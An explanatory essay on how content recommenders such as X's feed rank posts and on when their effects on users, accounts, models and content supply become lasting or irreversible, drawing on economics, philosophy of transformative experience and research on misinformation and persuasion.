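# Irreversible Harms of Content Recommendation

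## How a recommender works and where its effects can remain

A content recommender selects and orders posts, videos or other items for each user by a predicted score. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News as examples, and describes such systems as necessary because people publish so much each day. Many effects of a recommendation end when the user closes the app. An effect is lasting if it remains after the platform withdraws the recommendation. A lasting effect is irreversible if no stated means of reversal, such as deleting an item or treating a patient, restores the earlier condition within a stated time and cost.

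In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a short-video app shows a viewer a clip that promotes extreme fasting. The viewer watches to the end, follows the account behind the clip and three others like it, and over the next few weeks gets used to watching such clips until one in the morning. The platform then deletes the original clip for breaking its rules, but the viewer still remembers the advice, follows the four accounts and goes to bed at one.

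### How a platform assembles a feed

Most large platforms recommend content in much the same way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process into moderation, which removes items that break the rules, then candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because in 2023 it became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, and it has released newer versions since. However, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 points at which the 2025 version relied on models, lists or settings missing from the release. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

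A platform can have billions of items, too many to examine closely for each user, so a search that needs little computation first picks a pool of candidates. In the 2025 version of X's code, the pool held about 1,700 posts. Some came from accounts the user follows, and the system chose the rest from other accounts using models of users' interests and interactions. Filters then remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged for safety. In the fasting example, the four new follows matter at this step because, on a feed built this way, they add new fasting clips to the pool every evening.

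A statistical model next predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual inputs as the user's profile, the item's attributes, and context such as the time of day, the device and recent interactions. The outputs include the probability of a click and the dwell time, which is how long the user will keep looking. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in its description of the code it released in May 2026, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. Its engineers have removed all the hand-designed inputs and most of the hand-made rules, and the model works from the record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. One of the remaining rules lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

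The system then has to turn a list of predictions into one number. X does it with a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, and wₖ is the weight that X gives to that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each response is worth. In the version X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. By August 2026, X had cut the reply weight to 5.0. The table applies both reply weights to two posts with made-up predictions and keeps the other two weights the same.

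| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a garden | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.240 |
| Provocative claim about diets | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.445 | 0.190 |

For the diet post, the first score is 0.5 × 0.06 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.445. It ranks above the garden post, even though the user is five times as likely to like the garden post, because a reply has a much larger weight than a like. With the lower reply weight, the garden post ranks first, although the user and the forecasts are the same in both columns.

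These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's August 2026 code, makes this point to correct a popular belief that one report cancels 468 likes. A weight can also be large simply because the action is rare. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms adjust the weights frequently. According to X user Mick's reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps.

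The recommender orders items mostly by score, with some corrections. Platforms usually add variety at this stage, because a feed of near-identical items may hold a user's attention tonight but bore them within a month. In X's August code, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. The system picks 50 posts and shows 35. It picks extra because a final check after ranking removes posts that X has deleted or that break its rules. Deleting a post takes effect at this check and in the store of candidates. This changes what the feed can show next, but no part of the pipeline follows up with people who have already seen the post.

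Finally, the platform records what the user did, and the record affects later feeds. Some of the effect is quick, because a clip watched to the end this evening is an input to the next prediction for that user. The record also has a slower effect through training, in which engineers use many past responses to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how inputs become predictions. *DRanker* (2026) describes the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage, which engineers retrain frequently during the week on hundreds of millions of examples from several months of viewing.

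### Objective, policy, user state and the feedback loop

The objective is what engineers build a recommender to maximize. For a single feed on X, it is roughly the weighted sum above. Companies also judge versions of a recommender by their results over a longer period. Kuaishou is a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Tiantian He (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, counted a new ranking module there as a success because it raised time spent in the app by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of continued use by 0.196%.

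The policy is the rule the recommender uses to choose content for a user based on its data about them. It includes the whole pipeline: the sources of candidates, the learned parameters, the weights and the filters. An engineer who changes the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 changes the policy without changing the prediction model.

User state means everything about a user that affects later behavior, including beliefs, tastes, habits, mood and knowledge. The platform records only traces of it, such as follows, likes and seconds of viewing, and has to guess the rest. In the fasting case, the log contains four follows and a lot of viewing after midnight, but not the viewer's decision to stop eating breakfast. A platform can therefore erase its entire record of a user without changing the user state.

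The recommender and the viewer form a feedback loop. The policy selects a clip, and the viewer responds. The response changes the record, and the clip may also change the viewer. The next evening, the policy uses the updated record to choose a clip for a viewer who may be somewhat different. Nobody at the company has to intend the outcome, and every prediction can be accurate. The model predicted that the viewer would watch another fasting clip, and the viewer did. It is hard to tell from the log alone whether the recommender found an existing taste or helped create one.

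The log is also skewed because it contains responses only to items the recommender selected. If the app stops showing this viewer cooking videos, it gathers no new evidence about whether the viewer would still enjoy them. Some systems deliberately show items they have little data on. X's August code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This gives new posts a chance, but it only slightly corrects a log shaped mostly by the recommender's own selections.

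### Five places where an effect can remain

Effects of the fasting clip may remain in the viewer, the viewer's account, the ranking model, the supply of content and the world outside the platform. A remedy that works well for one of these can be useless for another.

The memory of the advice, the taste for such clips and the late bedtime are effects that remain in the viewer. Treatment, persuasion, practice or time can change them. A clinician can treat an eating disorder, and the viewer can work at going to bed earlier, though a patient who recovers completely may still remember what the clip recommended. Clearing the watch history may well help by reducing future reminders, but it does not undo the effects of past viewing.

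The account, which holds the user's follows, watch history and any topics they have selected, is easier to correct. X uses both the list of follows and the engagement history every time it builds a feed. The user can unfollow the four accounts and, where the platform allows it, clear the history. Hutchinson (2026) reported in June, in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, that Instagram now lets people choose topics for their main feed as well. Deleting the original clip leaves all four follows in place, and those accounts continue to supply candidates.

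Once the ranking model has been trained on users' responses, those responses also persist as small adjustments to its learned parameters, which it uses for every user. If many people watched the fasting clip to the end, the model may now predict longer viewing of similar clips for people who never saw it. Engineers can remove this effect by retraining the model on data that excludes those responses, but a user can't remove it by clearing a watch history that training has already used. A model trained from scratch on the last few months of data loses the effect of older responses once they fall outside that period, whereas a model that engineers keep updating from its existing parameters can retain it for longer.

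The line between account and model is not always clear, either. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes X's retrieval system as combining a user's recent history with a persistent learned representation of that user. If the user starts clicking on different things, the pool of candidates should change, but that change does not show that the system has lost what it learned from the user's earlier behavior.

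Ranking also changes what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking systems reward some messages, so posters learn what spreads and the content available to everyone gradually changes. If the fasting clip drew two million views before the platform removed it, other creators will have noticed and made their own versions, which somebody who installs the app next month will find. Deleting the original clip doesn't remove those versions, and neither does resetting one viewer's account. The platform can change the policy so that such clips stop earning an audience, which gives creators a reason to make something else, although the supply will shift only as fast as they do.

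Effects can also remain outside the platform. Other sites may have copies of a post, the viewer may have spent money on supplements, and a friend who has never opened the app may have started fasting too. Some of this spread counts in a post's favor. In X's August code, the predicted chance that a viewer will copy a post's link had 40 times the weight of the predicted chance of a like, though part of the gap presumably reflects how seldom people copy links. Retraining the recommender doesn't undo any of these outside effects, and the company may not know about them. Remedies have to come from others, such as another site that takes down its copy, a seller who gives a refund, or a court that awards damages.

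Deleting the clip is still worthwhile because it stops new viewers from finding it on the app, and if the clip's audience is growing, that may prevent most of the harm still to come. But deletion doesn't fully clear the effects from any of the five places, and because the feedback loop connects them, an effect cleared from one can return from another. Suppose the viewer unfollows the four accounts and wipes the history but still picks up the phone at midnight with the same tastes. The app has plenty of fasting clips, and the model predicts that people who watch at that hour will finish them, so the app offers one or two. The viewer watches them through, and the history starts to fill up again. Conversely, a viewer who has lost all interest in fasting but never unfollowed the accounts may keep seeing clips about it in the feed.

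## What makes an effect irreversible and why that matters

The viewer in the fasting example can unfollow four accounts in seconds, may need months to get back to an earlier bedtime, and has no way to remove the advice from memory. Anyone who calls one of these effects irreversible has to specify the means of reversal and how much time, money and effort it may take. The viewer can't reverse the late bedtime within a week through willpower alone, but probably can within six months with the help of a good sleep clinic.

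In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 papers that relied heavily on one or both concepts and found that 74.7% never defined them. Some papers used "irreversible" in a relative sense, for a change that people can't undo on a time scale they care about. Others used it categorically, for a change that can never be undone, such as extinction.

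The review also quotes two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The panel's fifth assessment called a change irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. Its sixth called a change irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the time scale of interest. If a thirty-second clip upsets someone for two days, the upset is irreversible by the older definition, because two days is thousands of times longer than thirty seconds. By the newer one, with a month as the time scale of interest, it is reversible. The newer definition suits recommenders better because a clip that lasts seconds can have effects that take days to wear off.

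Both definitions consider only recovery through natural processes. People can also apologize, retrain, sue or see a doctor, so a definition for recommenders has to include the means of reversal. Waiting counts as one of these means and usually takes the least effort.

Reversibility also comes in degrees. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, makes it depend on how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether what was lost can be replaced. Whether a substitute counts depends on how closely it must match the original. A viewer who sleeps well again thanks to a new routine has recovered the sleep but not the old routine. If every detail must be restored, nothing is reversible, because time has passed. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, grants that any loss is irreversible in that sense. The word is therefore useful only when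 applied to a chosen part of the user state, such as bedtime or body weight.

### How fast an effect fades

The simplest assumption about an effect that nobody tries to undo is that the same share of it survives each period. This share is the carry-over rate, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), and it gives the formula

effect after t periods = initial effect × ρ^t

To find the half-life, set ρ^t equal to one half and solve for t:

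half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a weekly carry-over rate of 0.9, the half-life is −0.693 / −0.105, or about 6.6 weeks.

| Weekly carry-over rate (ρ) | Half-life | Share left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 59% |
| 0.999 | 693 weeks (about 13 years) | 95% |
| 1 | never halves | 100% |

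When ρ is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change how long an effect lasts, but a short study will struggle to detect them. After four weeks, an effect with a weekly carry-over rate of 0.99 retains 96% of its size, and one with a rate of 0.999 retains 99.6%. A carry-over rate can only be interpreted with its period, since 0.9 per week is the same as 0.985 per day.

Repetition can also turn an effect too weak to notice in a single clip into a large one. If a feed adds the same small amount to an effect every week, and a fraction ρ of the effect carries over from each week to the next, the total levels off at the weekly amount divided by 1 − ρ. That is 10 times the weekly amount when ρ is 0.9 and 100 times when ρ is 0.99, although in the second case the total takes 69 weeks to get halfway there.

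Real effects often fade quickly at first and then hardly at all. Suppose an effect starts at 10 units, of which 8 halve every week and 2 never fade. After one week 6 units remain, so a researcher who stopped there would estimate ρ, the fraction that remains from one week to the next, at 0.6 and predict 0.06 units after ten weeks. The true figure would be about 2.0, more than thirty times as much. Studies of how habits decay therefore need long follow-ups.

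### Persistence, path dependence, lock-in and severity

The carry-over rate measures persistence, which is how long an effect lasts if left alone. A persistent effect can still be easy to reverse. The four follows in the fasting example have a carry-over rate of 1 because they stay in the account until somebody removes them, but the viewer can undo them with four taps. A brief effect can also have an irreversible consequence. If a false post convinces a voter that the polling station has closed, and the voter believes it for only the last hour of voting, they lose their chance to vote in that election.

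An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Two people with the same interests may have quite different feeds in March because one happened to see a cooking clip first in January and the other a fasting clip. If clearing both histories makes the feeds similar again, the path dependence was reversible. An irreversible effect doesn't have to be path dependent. Two people who read the same two film spoilers in opposite orders end up knowing the same endings, and neither can unlearn them.

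Lock-in depends mainly on the cost of leaving. A cook who has spent five years building an audience on one app can leave this afternoon, but would lose most of their income. Someone with two years' savings could manage that, but someone with only a month's could not.

People easily confuse an effect's severity, or how bad it is, with its irreversibility, and European law treats the two differently. Under the Digital Services Act (European Union, 2022), which regulates online platforms, the largest platforms are expected to weigh how severe and how probable their risks are. In the Act's preamble, possible irreversibility is one of several factors they could consider in judging how significant a harm is, along with how many people it may affect and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation.

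The EU's AI Act mixes the two more closely. myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)* reproduces the clause, which concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcome with the technical solutions available. Under this clause, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. This is a sensible legal safeguard because it stops a company from defending an injury on the ground that the patient will recover. But it is a poor description of reversibility, since a bruise is an adverse impact on health and heals in a week or two.

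### Whether the earlier state can still be reached

An earlier user state is reachable if some sequence of available actions leads back to it. Reachability requires only that such a sequence exists, while the definition of irreversibility also limits the time and money it can take. If no such sequence exists, more time or money won't help, and the only useful precaution is to avoid leaving the state. This is why some researchers want to penalize an optimizer for making states unreachable.

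Removing the cause of a change is sometimes not enough to reverse it. Suppose a viewer starts scrolling past midnight once the app sends five notifications an evening. Cutting the number to four changes nothing, and the viewer returns to an earlier bedtime only after a month with no notifications. Environmental scientists call this pattern hysteresis. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition by the climate scientist Tim Lenton, which counts a change as irreversible if undoing the original push isn't enough and recovery takes a larger one. By that standard the late bedtime is irreversible, even though the viewer can still return to an earlier one. A platform that knew this would have a reason to try a month without notifications.

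A platform can rarely be sure that a user has returned to their earlier state. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether a remedy restored the earlier situation. If a user's midnight viewing stops, the platform's log looks the same whether the user is asleep or using another app.

### Hard cases

A death is easy to classify as irreversible because nothing can bring the person back. A court can award money to the family, but this compensates them for the loss without reversing it.

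If a post gives away a film's ending two days before someone sees it, nothing anyone can do will make that person forget it by then. Over twenty years the person may well forget, and could then watch the film as if for the first time. So the effect is irreversible within two days and possibly reversible within twenty years. It is also trivial, which shows that an irreversible effect may deserve very little attention.

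A language learned from videos fades without use, but it seldom disappears completely, and people usually relearn a language faster than they first learned it. The change is therefore irreversible for most practical purposes, though hardly anyone would want to reverse it.

An insult can keep affecting someone's behavior after they have forgotten it. For example, a person might read a cruel comment in March, stop posting drawings because of it, and still not post any in June, when they no longer remember the comment. Anyone who says that the insult has worn off therefore has to specify which part of the user state they mean.

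Grief raises a different difficulty because recovery does not erase the suffering that came before it. Two years after a loss, a mourner may feel much as they did before it, but they have still lived through two bad years. The decay formula can represent both the recovery and the accumulated grief. If grief starts at 10 units and has a monthly carry-over rate of 0.9, it falls below 1 unit within two years, while the total over all months approaches 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 units. Reversibility concerns the person's eventual state, while harm also includes what they went through before reaching it.

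The hardest case is a taste that the person now endorses. A man who used to find chess dull watches a hundred recommended chess videos and comes to love the game. He could probably lose interest again by avoiding chess for a few years, but he doesn't want to, and he now thinks his earlier indifference was a mistake. We can use the definition to describe his situation, but not to decide whether anything has gone wrong.

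### When a lasting change is a harm

Irreversible changes are often good. Learning to read is close to irreversible, and few people regret it. Harm therefore needs its own test. One can compare the person's life with the baseline, which is what would have happened without the recommendation, ask whether their earlier self would reject the change, or ask whether their later self does. These tests can give different results when the recommender has caused a preference shift, a change in what the user wants.

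In an invented case, a woman sings in a choir most evenings, then gradually gives it up for a video app. The table shows how each way of spending her evenings scores, from 0 to 10, by the values she held before and by those she holds now.

| | Evenings at choir | Evenings on the app |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier values | 6 | 3 |
| By her present values | 4 | 9 |

She has lost 3 points by her earlier values and gained 5 by her present ones. Comparing her with the baseline doesn't help until somebody chooses which set of values to use. The comparison works better for outcomes that don't depend on her tastes, such as her health or income, but the baseline is still open to dispute, because without this app she might have stayed in the choir or found another app that was just as absorbing.

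There is reason to consider the earlier self's view, since the recommender hadn't yet changed its values, but the earlier self may not know enough. The philosopher L. A. Paul developed this point in a 2014 book on what she calls transformative experience. The book set off a wide debate in philosophy and beyond, according to Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates Paul's two kinds of change with tasting durian and becoming a parent. Tasting durian changes what you know, because hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what it is like to eat one or whether you'll enjoy it. Becoming a parent can also change what you care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term for experiences that do both.

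If Paul is right, the singer's earlier score of 3 was partly a guess about a life she hadn't lived, based on standards she would later drop. Letting the earlier self veto the change would also rule out much of education, which often gives people tastes they didn't ask for.

The singer never faced a single big choice about whether to become someone who prefers the app. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative changes build up gradually over long periods, and that they can be bad as well as good. This describes the effect of a feed better than the example of parenthood does.

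Asking the later self avoids the problem of ignorance but introduces a worse one, since the change may have produced the approval. The viewer in the fasting example may be grateful for the clips and refuse treatment, but if the viewer has developed an eating disorder, the refusal may be part of the illness. In other cases, the later self would approve of either choice or of neither. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) imagines an Oxford philosopher who would come to prefer life as a fiddler in Sweden after moving there. If the philosopher would be just as content with Oxford after staying, the later self would approve of either choice. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. They must do one or the other, and their later self will reject whichever they choose.

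Bykvist proposes judging a life only by how the person living it feels about it at the time. It doesn't matter what the same person would have thought of that life had they chosen a different one. For the singer, this leaves two numbers in the table, the 6 she gave the choir as a singer and the 9 she gives the app now, so the app scores higher. The rule can also guide the person wondering about marriage, who should compare how they would feel about each life while living it.

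However, Bykvist's comparison would favor an app that lowered people's standards until they rated any evening at 9, so making users easy to please would count as doing them good. It also assumes that a 9 given at one time and a 6 given at another are on the same scale, which nobody knows how to check.

Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, tries to give every self a say. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, surveys several earlier solutions before turning to this one. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes the person as a kind of corporate body made up of selves with different values. A simplified version for the singer has one earlier and one later self, with weight w on the earlier self and 1 − w on the later. If she stays in the choir and keeps her values, both selves score her life at 6. The life with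 the app scores

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

The choir is better if the weight w is more than 0.5. If each self is weighted by the number of years it lasts, the values a change produces count more the longer the change lasts, so permanence counts in the change's favor. A company that earns money from the app should not choose w.

None of these scores reflects how the change came about. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that outside forces can change what a person values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. The singer might try the app out of curiosity, or its ranking model might have learned that she watches longest when she is lonely. The table would be the same in both cases, but the second is more troubling.

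Claims of harm are strongest when they concern things that people value both before and after the change. A fasting viewer who faints at work from lack of food is worse off than at baseline by any values they are likely to have held. The singer's case is much less clear, and anyone who calls her change a harm should say whose values they are using.

### Why irreversibility can make waiting worthwhile

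Sunstein gives two reasons to take special care with irreversible losses. The first is that some losses are unique, so nothing could replace them. The second is that a person who avoids an irreversible step remains free to act on what they learn later. This second reason applies to content recommendation because even a planner who knows exactly what counts as harm may not know whether a new kind of content will cause it.

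Economists worked out this second reason in two papers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be permanent. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris, and proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. The extra value of postponing such a step is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by the delay.

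Suppose a platform is considering a new type of content that will be worth +5 per period if it is good and −6 per period if it is bad. The chance that it is good is 0.6. The platform is planning for two periods and will know whether the content is good by the start of the second.

| Plan | Total if good | Total if bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it now, with permanent effects | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
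| Wait one period, then show it only if good | +5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Show it now and withdraw it without trace if bad | +10 | −6 | 3.6 |

If the effects are permanent, showing the content now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 (top row), so waiting is better, at 3.0. If the platform can withdraw the content without trace, showing it now is better, at 3.6. The odds and the values per period are the same throughout, so reversibility alone changes the best choice.

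A planner who overlooked the information gained by waiting would value waiting at only 0.6, the average value of one period, and would therefore show the content at once. The information adds 2.4, the quasi-option value, which equals the 0.4 chance of bad content multiplied by the loss of 6 that the platform avoids. Sunstein describes such caution as paying a premium for flexibility, and here the premium is the expected first-period gain of 0.6 that the platform gives up.

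Most effects are partly reversible. Suppose the platform shows the content now and withdraws it if it is bad, but a share ρ of the harm carries over into the second period. This plan is worth 3.6 − 2.4ρ. Waiting is better if ρ is above 0.25, so in this example a harm that is mostly reversible can still justify a delay.

The argument for waiting needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the platform would know nothing more after one period, waiting would be worth 0.6 and showing the content now would still be worth 1.2. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a conference paper on the timing of investment, finds that uncertainty has no effect on when to act if there is no irreversibility. Its argument therefore supports showing the content at once if the platform can truly withdraw it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more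 widely than economists had recognized, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade a benefit in one period for one in another.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A platform that holds back a flood warning until it has studied how users respond can't then deliver the warning on time. A platform may therefore need to show urgent content to keep its options open.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land, as *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains. This assumption suits forests better than content feeds. A platform may sometimes learn this way, for instance from research on similar content elsewhere, but often it can find out what a new type of content does to people only by showing it to some of them.

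A small trial is the usual compromise. Suppose the platform shows the content to 1% of its users in the first period, the effects on them are permanent, and the trial reliably shows whether the content is good. The average value per user is then 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.98, almost the 3.0 it would be if the platform could learn this without exposing anyone. But if the content is bad, only the people in the trial are harmed. On a platform with a million users, that is 10,000 people, each of whom bears the full loss of 12. Whether they agreed to take part, and whether the platform can compensate them, matters more than the 0.02 reduction in average value.

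The trial also has to detect the harm. If it misses half of bad content, its value falls from 2.98 to 1.79, and if it misses more than three-quarters, the platform would do at least as well by showing the content to everyone at once. Slow effects are the most likely to be missed, because a two-week trial can measure extra viewing time but may end before a new habit has formed. If people in the trial share what they have seen with friends outside it, the exposed group is larger than 1%, and the comparison with everyone else will understate the effect.

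## Information that has been seen or disclosed

Nobody can delete a memory, so the usual way to undo the effect of a false post is to correct it. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested how well corrections work, mostly with short invented news stories. A correction usually helps, but many people keep reasoning from the false information even though they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

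### What a correction leaves behind

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the standard experiment in 1994. Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused it, and a later one retracts this. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, such a series usually has 10 to 15 statements, followed by open-ended questions. For example, a researcher might ask what could have caused the explosions. The question doesn't mention the materials, so a participant who brings them up is probably still relying on the retracted claim.

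Researchers compare people who read a false claim and then a correction with people who read only the claim and people who never read the claim. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically reduces reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it.

Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after a correction vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples and found that people who had read a correction still differed from people who had never seen the claim by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations (SD), a large effect. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, or roughly 0.1 SD. Part of the gap may be because *Debunking* drew on a few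 laboratory reports, many of which used stories like the warehouse fire.

The effect also depends on what the false claim is about. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants were given one damaging false statement about a person, which was then retracted. The statement strongly lowered their opinion of the person at first, but after the retraction one experiment found a small remaining influence and the other two found none.

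One explanation for the effect is that the claim and its correction compete in memory, and sometimes people recall only the claim. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* contrasts this with a mental-model account, in which people build a picture of how an event happened and a retraction leaves that picture without a cause. Johnson and Seifert found that a retraction worked better when it supplied another cause for the fire. The mental-model account may also explain why people give up a false statement about someone's character more easily, since an opinion of a person need not depend on any one fact.

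Everyone in these experiments reads the correction, but on a feed it competes with other posts for a place, and many people who saw the original post will never see it. *Vaccination against misinformation* finds that inoculation, in which people learn about misleading techniques and see an example refuted, reduces the effect. Inoculation can prepare people for later claims, but a platform can't use it to take back a clip it has already shown.

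### How quickly belief and persuasion fade

People can also find a claim more credible simply because they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) measured how long this illusory truth effect lasts. British adults sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave ratings immediately and after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time. The researchers chose statements that few people would know to be true or false, and analyzed results from 567 participants.

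| Time since first reading | Rating of repeated statements | Rating of new statements | Gap | Share of first gap left | Half-life since previous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% | |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% | 1.2 days |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% | 11 days |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% | 24 days |

The last column, calculated from the gaps by taking a month as 30 days, shows that no single carry-over rate fits. A fifth of the gap remained after a month, though participants had read each repeated trivia statement only once before. At the first day's rate, the gap would by then have been far too small to measure. The gaps are averages, and not every participant showed one. Immediately after reading, 75% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, and a month later 61% did.

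Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They put the average illusory truth effect at 0.37 SD after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. For news headlines it was 0.17 SD. They found no steady decline with time, but the studies they compared used different materials and tasks. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at every interval, so their figures are a better guide to how the effect fades.

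How people first read a statement made more difference. The effect was 0.47 SD when participants read passively and 0.10 SD when they had to judge whether each statement was true. Scrolling through a feed is probably closer to passive reading. Telling people at the first exposure that a statement was false could even make repeated statements seem less true than new ones. However, Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from simply labeling statements as false, although they had only five measurements of this.

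Persuasion often fades faster. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched television advertising in the 2000 US presidential campaign with interviews of about 12,000 potential voters. Different people answered each day, so the researchers could compare the effect of that day's advertisements with that of older ones. They estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days, and only one or two days in the 2006 races for governor and Congress.

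If an advertisement's effect kept halving every four days, less than 0.1% of it would remain after six weeks. Hill and colleagues estimated that 5 to 10% remained in the presidential race, depending on the formula they used for the decay. Advertisements from the last week of the campaign accounted for about half of the total effect on Election Day, and those from the previous five weeks accounted for the rest. The effect also appeared in county voting results, so even a change of mind that lasted a few days could alter a vote.

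Other researchers interview the same people twice. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives two reasons why an effect might have shrunk by the second interview. People may have forgotten what they read, or they may have first given the answers the researchers seemed to want, in which case part of the effect measured in the first interview was not real.

Some recent studies of this kind find more durable changes after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people discussed political issues with a chatbot, and 36 to 42% of the immediate effect on their views remained a month later. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about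 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

Hill and colleagues explain the difference by how much thought people give to a message. Most people who see an advertisement don't think carefully about it. If someone asks for their opinion the next day, they form one from whatever they remember, and it changes once they forget the advertisement. People who do think carefully about a message update their overall judgment and remember that, so their opinion can outlast any memory of the message. In an experiment Hill and colleagues describe, strong arguments about urban growth had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard. A conversation requires people to respond to each argument, which may be why its effects last longer.

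Factual knowledge, unlike an opinion, doesn't depend on a person staying persuaded. The viewer in the fasting example may lose enthusiasm for fasting within a month and still know exactly what the clip recommended. A reminder can bring the details back years later, especially if the viewer has already acted on them. Strong emotion also helps some memories last.

### Distressing content

To study unwanted memories, psychologists show volunteers a distressing film and ask them to keep a diary for about a week. Most report a few scenes that come back uninvited, usually less often as the days pass. But researchers screen out people who seem likely to be badly affected, so these experiments show little about how such material affects the most vulnerable users of a feed.

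*Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 Americans two to four weeks after the 2013 attack. People who had followed coverage for six or more hours a day in the first week reported more acute stress, such as intrusive memories, than people who had been at or near the bombings. The analysis adjusted for earlier records of participants' mental health, but people who were already more upset by the attack may have followed more coverage, so the survey doesn't show how much of the stress the coverage caused.

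The same problem affects research on self-harm content. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of Exposure to Self-Harm on Social Media*, surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen such content on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. This order is consistent with the content causing harm, but people already at risk may also be more likely to see it, either because they look for it or because the recommender has detected their interest.

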